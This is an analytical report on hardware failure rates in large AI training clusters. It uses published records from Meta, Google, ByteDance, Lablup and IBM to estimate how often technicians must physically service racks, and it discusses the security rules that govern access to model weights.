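# Hardware failures and technician access in large AI training clusters

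## Failures, repairs and access rules in a training cluster

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation) that work together on one job for weeks or months. With so many parts, something breaks every day, and in the largest clusters many times a day. Software can work around most of these failures, but some still lead to a technician opening a rack. The machines in that rack hold pieces of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so it matters who touches the equipment and how often.

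*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cluster run by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, recovers when a chip fails. Monitoring software typically detects the fault in about a minute. It stops the job, removes the faulty server and activates a spare that has already passed its self-checks. The job then resumes from its last saved state. Without a ready spare, a restart on 10,000 chips often took more than ten minutes. In tests on 16,384 chips, ready spares made recovery up to eleven times faster. If the faulty server's hardware is broken, a person has to attend to it, but the visit can wait because the job no longer needs that server.

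### The hardware in the rack

The accelerators in most published failure records are GPUs, graphics processors adapted to AI work. Each has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the South Korean software company Lablup on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, lists 192 gigabytes of HBM per GPU. This memory fails in small patches, and the GPU substitutes spare rows for bad ones. After eight substitutions for uncorrectable errors in one memory bank, the GPU raises a failure flag, and a technician has to replace the whole GPU because a memory stack cannot be replaced separately.

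A server is one computer in the cluster. In older designs it holds eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory, drives, network cards and power supplies. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta cluster in which each rack holds two servers and a switch, the device that passes data between machines. A pod is 192 racks, which together hold 3,072 GPUs. Eight pods in one building make a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs in about 1,500 racks.

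The cables connecting all of this also break. Longer links are usually optical, with a plug-in module called a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. Each of the 63 servers in the Lablup cluster has eight network ports for training traffic alone. If all those links were optical, they would need 504 cables and 1,008 transceivers, not counting links between switches.

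Newer machines pack far more into a single rack. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) studied two clusters at Meta in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* and expected Nvidia's GB200 design to change the unit of repair from the server to the rack.

### Why one fault stops thousands of chips

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so engineers split the model and its training data across many. In each step of synchronous training, every GPU computes its share, the GPUs exchange results, and they all update the weights together. No GPU can continue until the exchange finishes, so a single failed GPU leaves thousands of others idle, and a slow server delays the whole job.

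A server that keeps running but produces invalid numbers can do more damage than one that stops, because those numbers spread through the exchange between servers into the weights and then into the saved copies. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026), an account of training on a US supercomputer, calls this a soft failure. The Aurora software checks each process for invalid values, and when it finds one, it stops the run and relaunches it with a spare in place of the suspect server.

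Those saved copies, called checkpoints, record the weights and the optimizer state, which consists of running statistics that the training algorithm keeps about the weights. After a failure, the job returns to the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint roughly every 2 hours 13 minutes during the main phase of training. The job lost an average of 0.98 hours of progress per abnormal termination, across 23 terminations, and reloading at startup took a median of 31 minutes.

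Saving more often loses less work but pauses training more. The standard compromise is

T = √(2δM)

where T is the interval between checkpoints, δ the time one save takes and M the average time between failures. With Lablup's δ of 18 seconds and M of 56.2 hours, T comes to about 45 minutes, a third of the interval the operators used.

Recovery can be much faster than Lablup's. In *Leto*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) measured a recovery time of 88 seconds on 64 GPUs, using checkpoints stored in other servers' memory and a partly prepared spare. Setup and loading took 35 seconds, and repeating lost work took 53. These techniques shorten the job's wait but do not repair the broken server.

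### Four events that are easy to confuse

"Failure" can mean any of four things. A component fault occurs when a part stops working or works incorrectly. An interruption is an event that stops or restarts a training job, whether or not any hardware needs repair. A repair ticket is the record operators open when they want a machine examined or fixed. A rack visit is one occasion when a person physically handles equipment in a rack.

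The counts can differ widely. In one case at ByteDance, a single interruption led to the removal of six servers, two of which had faulty hardware. The job had hung during an evaluation step, and the software traced the problem to that group of servers. It removed them all and restarted the job on spares, because finding the exact source would have kept thousands of GPUs idle. Several days of stress testing then revealed the faults, which were in the GPU cores. Wan and colleagues do not report how many technician visits followed.

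Many interruptions involve no broken hardware. Over three months, 17.3% of the incidents in ByteDance's training jobs were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Even a GPU error may not need a technician on site. Lablup sorts the error codes from Nvidia's driver by remedy. A contained memory error requires restarting the session, certain faults in the links between GPUs require resetting the GPU, and a GPU that has dropped off the server's internal bus requires rebooting the server. Operators can normally do all of this remotely, though a fault that keeps coming back may still need hands-on work.

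The share of failures that a restart on the same hardware resolves depends heavily on the cluster. Kim and colleagues cite 22.7% across 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Not all the remaining failures need a technician, because a reset, a reboot or a software correction would fix some of them.

Some visits also follow no interruption. In Meta's research clusters, automatic health checks run on every server every five minutes. If a check finds a serious problem, the scheduler removes the server at once and restarts its job elsewhere. If the problem is milder, the scheduler lets the job finish before sending the server for repair. Lablup describes a GPU that substituted 254 rows of memory over about 55 days, all for correctable errors, without the driver logging any error codes. Operators replaced the GPU when the server no longer recognised it, and a count based on error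 codes would have missed that replacement.

For those 55 days, Lablup reports 17 failure events, 21 failures when counted by server and time, and 23 abnormal terminations of training runs. All three counts are reasonable, but none measures rack visits. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions and needed "significant manual intervention" only three times. That second figure doesn't measure rack visits either, because it covers only keeping the job running, and automation can drop a server with a dead GPU but did not install the new one.

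### Estimating rack visits

The number of visits follows from a short calculation:

rack visits per day = servers × failure rate × hands-on share × visits per repair + visits for faults that never interrupt a job

Failure rates are usually given as failures per 1,000 server-days, which is the number of failures divided by server-days (servers times days) and multiplied by 1,000. The hands-on share is the fraction of failures that end in a rack visit instead of a remote reset, reboot or software fix. The number of visits per repair rises above one when a technician has to come back with another part, and can fall below one when a single visit deals with several machines.

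The first two terms explain why failures grow in proportion to cluster size. If a server fails on average once in 200 days, or 5 times per 1,000 server-days, a cluster of 200 such servers has about one failure a day. A cluster of 2,000 has about ten a day, or one every 2.4 hours, even though each server is just as reliable.

Kokolis and colleagues tested this proportionality on jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs and found that it held well for the larger of these jobs. They measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on one cluster. For a job on 16,384 GPUs, or 2,048 servers, that rate would mean 13.3 failures a day, or one every 1.8 hours. Their second cluster, which had the same design but a different mix of work, had a rate of 2.34, which would mean one failure every five hours for a job of the same size.

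*Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or one every three hours at 16,384 GPUs and one every 30 minutes at 100,000. With eight GPUs to a server, this is about 3.8 failures per 1,000 server-days. Epoch AI derived the rate from the Llama 3 interruptions, some of which were software bugs, so it overstates how often hardware broke.

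The full calculation below is for 2,000 servers. The rate of 5 is close to what Meta measured, and the other inputs are placeholders to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Input | Result per day |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,000 servers × 5 per 1,000 server-days | 10 |
| Failures needing hands | hands-on share of 0.4 | 4 |
| Visits for those failures | 1.25 visits per repair | 5 |
| All rack visits | plus 1 visit for faults without an interruption | 6 |

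Failure rates can vary widely around their average. On the first Meta cluster, the 30-day average moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year. With the other inputs fixed, the example would range from 3.5 to 18.5 visits a day. The true range is probably narrower, because the inputs do not move independently. For instance, a driver bug caused one of the surges at Meta, and such a bug raises the failure rate while lowering the share of failures that need hands-on work.

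Some evidence suggests that the failure rate tracks physical work over longer periods. The first Meta cluster failed 2.8 times as often as the second, and staff swapped its GPUs at about three times the rate. The work also falls unevenly across machines. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 servers, under 2% of either cluster, that kept causing job failures after passing ordinary checks. Technicians may therefore return to the same few racks repeatedly.

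### Why a visit matters for security

A repair gives someone a legitimate reason to access equipment that a thief or saboteur would want to reach. A person at an open rack could remove a drive containing data, attach an unauthorized device, or alter firmware, the low-level software stored inside a component. They could also damage equipment or cause it to fail later.

A visit to the storage racks exposes more of a model to theft than a visit to one GPU server. ByteDance's system keeps checkpoint copies in the memory and on the solid-state drives of the training servers, but each server holds only a fraction of the model. In Lablup's cluster, one checkpoint came to 1,295 gigabytes, an average of about 20 from each server, and the complete checkpoint went to shared storage.

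RAND (2024), the US research organisation, listed 38 ways an attacker might steal model weights. They include gaining direct physical access to sensitive systems, planting portable devices, and bribing or extorting staff. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how feasible physical attacks are. They largely agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and a technician with a valid badge is an insider. The study covers only theft and not sabotage, which is a further concern.

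Some of the people working on the racks will not be the operator's employees. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor.

Three kinds of rule address these risks. Two-person integrity requires at least two authorised people to be present, so that nobody is alone with protected equipment. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a closely related term, *two-person control*, under which each person must also be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so a guard who knows nothing about servers would not qualify.

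An escort is an authorised person who accompanies and watches someone without access rights. Under the federal maintenance rule that FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, publishes for providers, the supervisor must be technically competent as well as authorised. A vendor's engineer and one escort do not satisfy two-person integrity, because only the escort is authorised, so a site that applied both rules would need three people at the rack.

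Device controls are rules on the tools, laptops, storage media and spare parts that enter a protected room, and on the parts that leave it. RAND's second-highest security level bans unauthorised devices, and its highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), adds routine inspections. The work of device controls grows with the number of objects, while the staff time needed for escorts and second technicians depends on the length of the visit. Even for a simple GPU swap, a technician brings in tools and a new part, then takes out the tools and the old part.

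## Failure rates in Meta's training runs on 16,000 to 100,000 GPUs

Much of the public evidence on failure rates comes from Meta. The company has released interruption records for a job on 16,384 GPUs in 2024 and another on about 32,000 GPUs in 2026, along with a figure for 100,000 GPUs. Scaled to 100,000 GPUs, these imply different rates of about 47, 29 and 80 interruptions a day, respectively.

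### Llama 3: 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, mostly to upgrade firmware or to change settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected.

With eight GPUs to a server, the job used 2,048 servers, which makes 110,592 server-days. The rate of unexpected interruptions was therefore

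419 ÷ 110,592 × 1,000 = 3.8 per 1,000 server-days

or 7.8 a day, one every 3.1 hours. A slightly different figure also circulates. Wan and colleagues write that Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. That matches 54 days divided by all 466 stops, so it appears to count planned upgrades and software bugs as hardware failures.

Meta sorted the unexpected interruptions by cause. The shares in this table come from dividing Meta's counts by 419.

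| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
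| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
| Other server parts | 14 | 3.3% |
| Software dependency | 2 | 0.5% |

Meta's table attributes 30.1% of unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, but the count it lists, 148 out of 419, is 35.3%. The mistake is probably in the percentage, because the table's counts add up to 419 while its percentages add up to only 95%. The mistake also affects Meta's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of unexpected interruptions. The six GPU-related causes, including silent data corruption (wrong results with no error message), account for 268 interruptions, or 64%.

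Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Causes involving GPUs, other server parts, the network or unplanned maintenance add up to 356 interruptions, or 85%. By either count, hardware interrupted the job about three times per 1,000 server-days.

The figure of three interruptions that needed significant manual intervention counts difficult job recoveries, not repairs. The 14 interruptions from "other server parts" include three from power supplies, three from drives and two from server chassis. Software cannot replace these parts, so technicians almost certainly made more than three rack visits. The total depends mainly on how many of the 268 GPU interruptions led to a replacement, which Meta does not report.

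The record also leaves out servers that the job was not using, which held a third of the cluster's roughly 24,000 GPUs. If those GPUs failed at the same rate, the whole cluster had 11 to 12 failures a day.

### The 32,000-GPU job: fewer failures per server

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that averaged 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With about 4,000 servers, that is roughly nine a day, only slightly more than the Llama 3 job had on half as many GPUs.

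At this rate, the 678 unexpected interruptions listed would take about ten weeks to accumulate. The last two columns of the table below show the counts from both jobs as interruptions per 1,000 server-days.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share | Rate | Llama 3 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 155 | 22.9% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| PCIe device | 122 | 18.0% | 0.41 | not listed |
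| Communication timeout | 61 | 9.0% | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Faulty GPU compute | 50 | 7.4% | 0.17 | 1.34 |
| Software bug | 48 | 7.1% | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Operating-system kernel fault | 39 | 5.8% | 0.13 | not listed |
| System reboot | 38 | 5.6% | 0.13 | not listed |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Network switch or cable | 36 | 5.3% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
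| Solid-state drive | 30 | 4.4% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 8 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% | 0.02 | not listed |
| System memory | 2 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Cooling | 2 | 0.3% | 0.01 | not listed |
| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 1 | 0.1% | under 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **All causes** | **678** | **100%** | **2.3** | **3.8** |

Chance is unlikely to explain the lower rate. If interruptions are independent, the margin of error is about 10% on the Llama 3 count of 419 and 8% on the later count of 678. The Llama 3 rate would then be between 3.4 and 4.2, and the later rate between 2.1 and 2.5. The real margins are wider because interruptions cluster on bad machines, but the gap between the rates is large.

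Most of the improvement came from a drop of almost 90% in the rate of GPU compute faults. Some of that drop may be due to relabeling, because some of the new PCIe failures were GPUs reporting memory or parity errors. PCIe is the internal bus that connects a server's GPUs, drives and network cards to its processors. Even if every PCIe failure were counted as a GPU fault, the combined rate would still have fallen by more than half, from 1.34 to 0.58.

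HBM became the largest cause of failures even though its failure rate fell slightly, because the rate of compute faults fell much more. A part can therefore rise in a ranking of causes by share without failing more often.

Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in compute faults to fixes for specific failure modes and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolating a suspect server before it crashes prevents an interruption, but someone may still have to visit the rack to examine it, so repair work may have fallen less than the interruption rate.

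One faulty server can also cause several interruptions. The team traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption to seven servers, an average of about five each. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and the engineers used the parameters' position in the model to find the server that held them.

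Other causes rarely need a technician. Rebooting the server usually cleared the kernel faults. A firmware bug that forced drives into a read-only state caused a growing number of the drive failures. Depending on the drive, the fix could be a remote update or a replacement.

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware, the same share Meta gave for Llama 3. The causes that clearly involve hardware add up to only 72%, even with server maintenance and numerical errors included. The 78% presumably also includes some of the reboots or kernel faults, which may or may not be caused by hardware.

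### The estimate of one failure every 18 minutes

The same paper says that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. That is 80 failures a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 server-days across 12,500 servers. It is nearly three times the rate the paper reports for 32,000 GPUs.

| Basis | Per 1,000 server-days | Per day at 100,000 GPUs | Time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 29 | 50 minutes |
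| Llama 3 job | 3.8 | 47 | 30 minutes |
| One failure per 50,000 GPU-hours | 3.8 | 48 | 30 minutes |
| One failure every 18 minutes | 6.4 | 80 | 18 minutes |

It is unclear whether Meta measured the 18-minute figure. Salpekar and colleagues first call it an estimate from their studies, later attribute it to production data, and finally treat it as an assumption when calculating efficiency. They ran a job on about 98,000 GPUs, but it was a short recovery test in which they deliberately shut down part of the job, so it could not show how often failures occur naturally. Unpublished measurements may exist, because they also refer to experience of training at around this scale.

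Server size does not explain the discrepancy. At 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers, the cluster would need almost 35,000 servers to have 80 failures a day. Each server would then hold 2.9 GPUs, but Meta's H100 servers hold eight.

The rate of 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days is also unlikely to be a large undercount. Salpekar and colleagues report that the 32,000-GPU job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training, so it lost 43 to 72 minutes a day. At a rate of 2.3, the job would have had about nine interruptions a day and lost an average of five to eight minutes to each, which is a plausible time for a restart. At a rate of 6.4, it would have had about 26 interruptions a day and lost an average of less than three minutes to each, but the first training step after a restart can take several minutes by itself.

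Failures might grow faster than the number of GPUs because a job on 98,000 GPUs spans several buildings, with more layers of network switches between distant servers. But to go from nine failures a day at 32,000 GPUs to 80 at 100,000, failures would have to grow almost with the square of the GPU count. Network switches and cables caused only 5.3% of interruptions in the smaller job. For them alone to account for the difference, their failure rate would have to rise about 35-fold.

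New hardware is a more plausible reason for a higher rate. Epoch AI notes that manufacturing flaws and installation mistakes usually make equipment fail more often during an initial break-in period, and it treats the Llama 3 cluster as past that stage. A newly built cluster of 100,000 GPUs might not be. Nobody outside Meta can check this without a failure log from such a cluster.

The closest numerical match comes from Meta's older research cluster, where Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days. The 98,000-GPU test used 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, which makes 12,288 servers:

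12,288 × 6.50 ÷ 1,000 = 79.9 failures a day, or one every 18.0 minutes

For exactly 100,000 GPUs, the result is 17.7 minutes. Kokolis and colleagues give about 15 minutes for jobs of roughly this size, and 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes, for 131,072 GPUs. The match suggests that Salpekar and colleagues took their figure from the older cluster's rate, but they do not show the calculation, and the match could be a coincidence.

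If that is the source, the estimate applies a rate from A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, to a cluster of H100s. The rate also reflects the conditions of a shared research cluster, where thousands of different jobs start each day. A second research cluster with the same design had a rate of 2.34, almost the same as the 32,000-GPU job. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one failure every 49 minutes. The two similar clusters therefore give estimates as far apart as the conflicting estimates for 100,000 GPUs.

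The choice of failure rate also affects how urgently operators need new recovery methods. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a ten-minute restart every 18 minutes would leave 44% of the time for training. With the same restart time, the Llama 3 rate would leave 67%, and the rate from their own 32,000-GPU job would leave 80%. The case for fault-tolerant training, in which most of the cluster keeps working while one part recovers, is strongest at the highest failure rate.

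### Two estimates of half an hour

Epoch AI's estimate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or 48 a day at 100,000 GPUs, is the Llama 3 rate in another unit:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours

Using only the 78% that Meta attributes to hardware would give one failure per 65,000 GPU-hours, or 37 a day at 100,000 GPUs.

*MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, cites a calculation that gives a similar interval from a different assumption. If each link between a network card and a switch lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links would have one fail about every 26 minutes.

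Meta's records suggest that link failures serious enough to stop a job are much rarer than the five-year estimate implies. The Llama 3 job had 35 interruptions from switches and cables in 884,736 GPU-days, or one for every 69 years of GPU operation. Including the seven network-card failures lowers this to 58 years. Links may fail more often without stopping the job, so five years could still be a reasonable guess for the time between repairs, but it looks too short by a factor of ten or more for the time between interruptions.

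### Evidence from Google, OpenAI and ByteDance

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports failure rates for the parts of Google's TPU v4 clusters. Google installs the TPU v4, a generation of its own accelerators, in groups of 4,096 chips, with four chips per server. On an average day, 0.08% of the servers, 0.005% of the cables between chips and 0.04% of the optical switches fail.

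At 100,000 chips, the calculation is:

- 25,000 servers × 0.08% = 20 failures a day
- 150,000 optical links × 0.005% = 7.5 failures a day
- about 1,170 optical switches × 0.04% = 0.5 failures a day

The total of 28 excludes the electrical cables inside each rack. Meta's rates give 22 a day for the 32,000-GPU job and 37 for Llama 3, counting only the 78% of interruptions that it attributes to hardware. Google's figure falls between them. Google records failed components whether or not they stop a job, while Meta counts interruptions, but the similar results make the range of about 20 to 40 hardware failures a day more credible.

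More recent Google figures measure goodput, the share of training time that produces useful progress, instead of failures. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0 on TPU v4 chips and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained across several groups of 8,960 newer chips in multiple data centres.

Goodput alone is not enough to calculate a failure rate. A loss of 7% is about 100 minutes a day, which could come from ten failures of ten minutes or 100 failures of one minute. Jouppi and colleagues identify the ordinary computers that each control four TPUs as the main threat to availability. A group of 9,216 Ironwood chips, the generation Google introduced in 2025, has 2,304 of these computers. At the TPU v4 server failure rate, nearly two would fail each day.

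OpenAI described even larger training jobs, on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs, in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026). Both jobs used a network that sends each stream of data over many paths. When a transceiver on one switch malfunctioned during the 50,000-GPU job, four links dropped repeatedly. Training slowed by about a quarter for a minute, then returned to full speed without a restart. In the 75,000-GPU job, operators had to reboot four switches, which also didn't stop the training.

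Such a network lowers the interruption rate without making cables or transceivers more reliable. OpenAI still schedules repairs for failed links between switches, but at low priority. A cluster like this could have few network interruptions but many network repairs, so its interruption rate would be a poor guide to how often technicians visit the racks.

Restart rates are also hard to scale up because some restarts are deliberate. Wan and colleagues describe a ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs that ran 28 times in ten days, which means 27 restarts. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 22 restarts per 1,000 server-days, or 270 a day at 100,000 GPUs. This projection is unrealistic because many of the restarts were made to adjust the training method or improve the code, and engineers do not make 100 times as many changes when a cluster is 100 times larger.

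Their platform-wide total is also hard to compare. Over three months they counted 38,236 failures with a clear error message, but these came from 778,135 jobs of many sizes. The labels also describe symptoms rather than causes. The largest category is CUDA errors, which Nvidia's GPU software reports and which can result from broken hardware or a programming mistake.

### Low, middle and high rates

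A reasonable range for clusters of H100-class GPUs is 2.3 to 6.4 failures per 1,000 server-days, with a middle rate of 3.8.

The low rate suits an operator that knows its hardware well and removes suspect servers early. It is the most recent measurement, but it may understate repair work because removing servers early prevents interruptions but not necessarily repairs. The middle rate comes from the smaller and older Llama 3 job, which has an equally detailed record of causes. The high rate has weaker support at 100,000 GPUs because it may be a projection from a different cluster. It is still a realistic planning case for new equipment or a bad period, since one of Meta's research clusters averaged a slightly higher rate over 11 months.

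These rates are for servers with eight GPUs. Rates per accelerator are easier to apply to machines with four accelerators or to whole racks. The three rates correspond to 0.29, 0.48 and 0.80 failures per 1,000 accelerators a day. Applying them to other machines assumes that failures depend mainly on the number of accelerators. The Llama 3 data broadly support this assumption, since GPUs accounted for 64% of interruptions.

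All three rates include, or may include, some software failures, so the share that needs a technician must be a fraction of all interruptions. If a repair record gives only the fraction of *hardware* failures that needed a technician, the failure rate should first be multiplied by about 0.78 to estimate the hardware failure rate. At the middle rate and 100,000 GPUs, that reduces 47 interruptions a day to 37 hardware failures, some of which a reset or reboot can fix.

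Failure rates on newer hardware could fall outside the range. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), a paper on keeping jobs running with failed GPUs, argues that failure rates will rise in designs that link dozens of GPUs in one rack, because these designs contain more memory and cables. Its simulations include a case that assumes three times the Llama 3 rate, which would mean about 142 failures a day at 100,000 GPUs.

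Some evidence supports the concern about memory. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which H100 GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s with 40 gigabytes. The H100s had 2.4 times the memory, so their error rate per gigabyte was about a third higher. But newer GPUs also limit the effects of more of these errors without disabling the hardware, and Meta's HBM interruptions became slightly less frequent between its two large jobs. More memory may therefore produce many more errors without a matching increase in replacements.

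## Which failures need a technician: repair records from other clusters

At 2.3 to 6.4 failures per 1,000 server-days, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has between 29 and 80 failures a day. No large operator appears to publish the share of failures that require a technician to work on the hardware by hand. The available records cover related measures, such as error codes, crashed servers and repair tickets. Together, they suggest that 20% to 60% of failures lead to hands-on work, with 40% as a middle estimate.

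### From alarm to repair

Nvidia's *Break-Fix Architecture*, guidance for cloud companies that rent out GPU servers, divides repair work into four steps: detect, triage, remediate and validate. Health checks run regularly on each server. If a check fails while a customer is using the server, the customer first tries a fix that leaves the server in place, such as resetting the GPU. If the fault remains, the customer returns the server to the operator, who may supply a replacement.

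The operator can then update firmware, upgrade software or reboot. If none of that works, the operator runs tests called field diagnostics to look for a broken part, and sends the part back to the manufacturer. The server has to pass its health checks again before the next customer gets it. Every step before removing the part can normally be done remotely, and Nvidia wants to automate as much as possible.

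The hands-on stage can take several rounds. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs machines that its monitoring has taken offline. Stress tests run for many hours, and software uses the results to pick a suspect from more than 100 replaceable parts. A technician carries out the recommended action, and the tests run again. For a suspected processor fault, the technician first reseats the processor (removes and reconnects it). If the machine still fails, the technician swaps the processor, and then the motherboard if that doesn't fix it. If too many rounds fail, expert technicians diagnose the machine themselves.

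Many of Google's failures can be fixed by reseating a part once. A failure can therefore require a rack visit even when no part is broken, and a count of replaced parts would not include that visit. If the first repair attempt fails, the next visit comes hours later, because the tests have to finish first.

Google's software now diagnoses 93.9% of cases on H100 machines and 82.8% on a new TPU platform without an expert. These figures cover only the decision about what to do, and a technician still does any physical work.

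The time a server spends out of service is also a poor measure of how much physical work it needs. On Delta, a US supercomputer examined in *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), operators reset a whole server when one GPU needs a reset, to keep the server's software consistent. Waiting for running jobs to finish, doing maintenance and rebooting can take up to 48 hours, possibly without anyone touching the machine. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of training on about 2,000 accelerators of a new type, reports that automation cut the average time to return a server to service from 55.5 hours to about five. But the five-hour figure holds only if a replacement is immediately available, and in practice the main delay was waiting for an outside company to service the accelerators.

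### Error codes and excluded servers at Lablup

Lablup's cluster of 63 B200 servers had 17 failures in 55 days:

17 ÷ (63 × 55) × 1,000 = 4.9 per 1,000 server-days

This is within the range from Meta's clusters, although, allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week on a similar-sized cluster of 60 servers used to train a language model. One problem a week would be a lower rate, 2.4 per 1,000 server-days.

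Ten of Lablup's 17 failures produced an error code from Nvidia's driver. Some produced two codes, so this table counts each failure once, under the code with the most drastic remedy.

| Code | Fault | Remedy | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | GPU memory page fault | Restart the application | 0 |
| 43 | GPU processing halted | Restart the application | 0 |
| 94 | Contained memory error | Restart the application | 2 |
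| 119 | GPU system processor timeout | Reset the GPU | 1 |
| 145, 149 | Error in a link between GPUs | Reset the GPU | 4 |
| 79 | GPU dropped off the server's internal bus | Reboot the server | 3 |

Lablup lists a reboot as the remedy for code 79, but later recommends that the software stop retrying and direct operators to contact support. If only these three failures needed a technician, the share would be 3 out of 17, or 18%. Seven other failures had no code, including two servers that stopped responding and several cases of slow performance. If those also needed a technician, the share would be 10 out of 17, or 59%.

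The lower figure assumes that every restart and reset worked, but some faults came back. One server lost contact with a GPU on 20 October and again on 9 November, then failed with a system processor timeout on 29 November. Another had the same link error twice in one day. An operator would probably want someone to examine both machines, whatever remedy is listed for the error code.

A technician's visit may not end the outage either. After one hardware replacement, the GPU software licences had not been renewed, so the repaired servers could not rejoin the pool. The training job needed 60 servers, and automatic restarts failed for hours until staff fixed the licences.

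Lablup also counted how often each server was left out of a multi-server training session. Over 73 days and 224 sessions, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. These three were mostly excluded on purpose, so the count doesn't by itself show that they were broken. When operators suspected a server of being slow, they kept it out of the main run by giving it a small job of its own. These small jobs covered all of one server's excluded time, 97% of another's and 69% of the third's.

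None of the three servers appears among the ten failures with error codes. The concentration of exclusions in these servers is also partly due to the cluster's size. A 60-server job on 63 servers always leaves three out, so any three that operators hold back for long will dominate the count. Exclusion counts are therefore a poor proxy for repair counts, but they show that a server can be bad enough to avoid for weeks without needing an urgent visit.

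### Servers that keep failing at Meta

The 40 servers that kept failing after passing ordinary checks were in Meta's two A100 research clusters, which had 6.50 and 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days. Kokolis and colleagues call such servers lemon nodes and built a detector to find them. It uses 28 days of each server's history, including its repair tickets, its distinct GPU error codes, how often it left service and how many jobs failed on it. They also tested whether researchers' own lists of servers to avoid would help. Many servers were on at least one list, but being listed did not correlate strongly with failure, which is another reason to distrust exclusion counts.

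The detector was more than 85% accurate. Removing the 40 servers cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. The causes were mostly physical:

| Cause | Share of repeatedly failing servers |
|---|---|
| GPU | 28.2% |
| Memory module | 20.5% |
| PCIe (the server's internal bus) | 15.4% |
| EUD (probably a failed Nvidia diagnostic) | 10.3% |
| Network card | 7.7% |
| BIOS (startup firmware) | 7.7% |
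| Power supply | 5.1% |
| Processor | 2.6% |
| Optics | 2.6% |

GPUs, memory modules, network cards, power supplies, processors and optics add up to 67%, and fixing them usually means replacing or reseating a part. Adding PCIe errors, which often come from a failing GPU or a poor electrical contact, raises the total to 82%. Only the BIOS problems look like clear candidates for a remote fix.

This share is much too high for failures in general, because the detector selects servers that resets did not fix. It is more useful as an estimate for faults that persist.

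### Crashes and vendor repairs at IBM

The monthly failure rate of 2–5% that other papers attribute to IBM is not a range of typical values. Gershon, Seelam and colleagues (2024), in *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*, report that an average of 2% of servers crashed each month over two years, and that 5% was the worst case. The servers were in Vela, an IBM cluster with eight A100 GPUs per server. In the units used for Meta's clusters, the rates are:

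- average: 2% ÷ 30.4 days = 0.66 per 1,000 server-days
- worst case: 5% ÷ 30.4 days = 1.6 per 1,000 server-days

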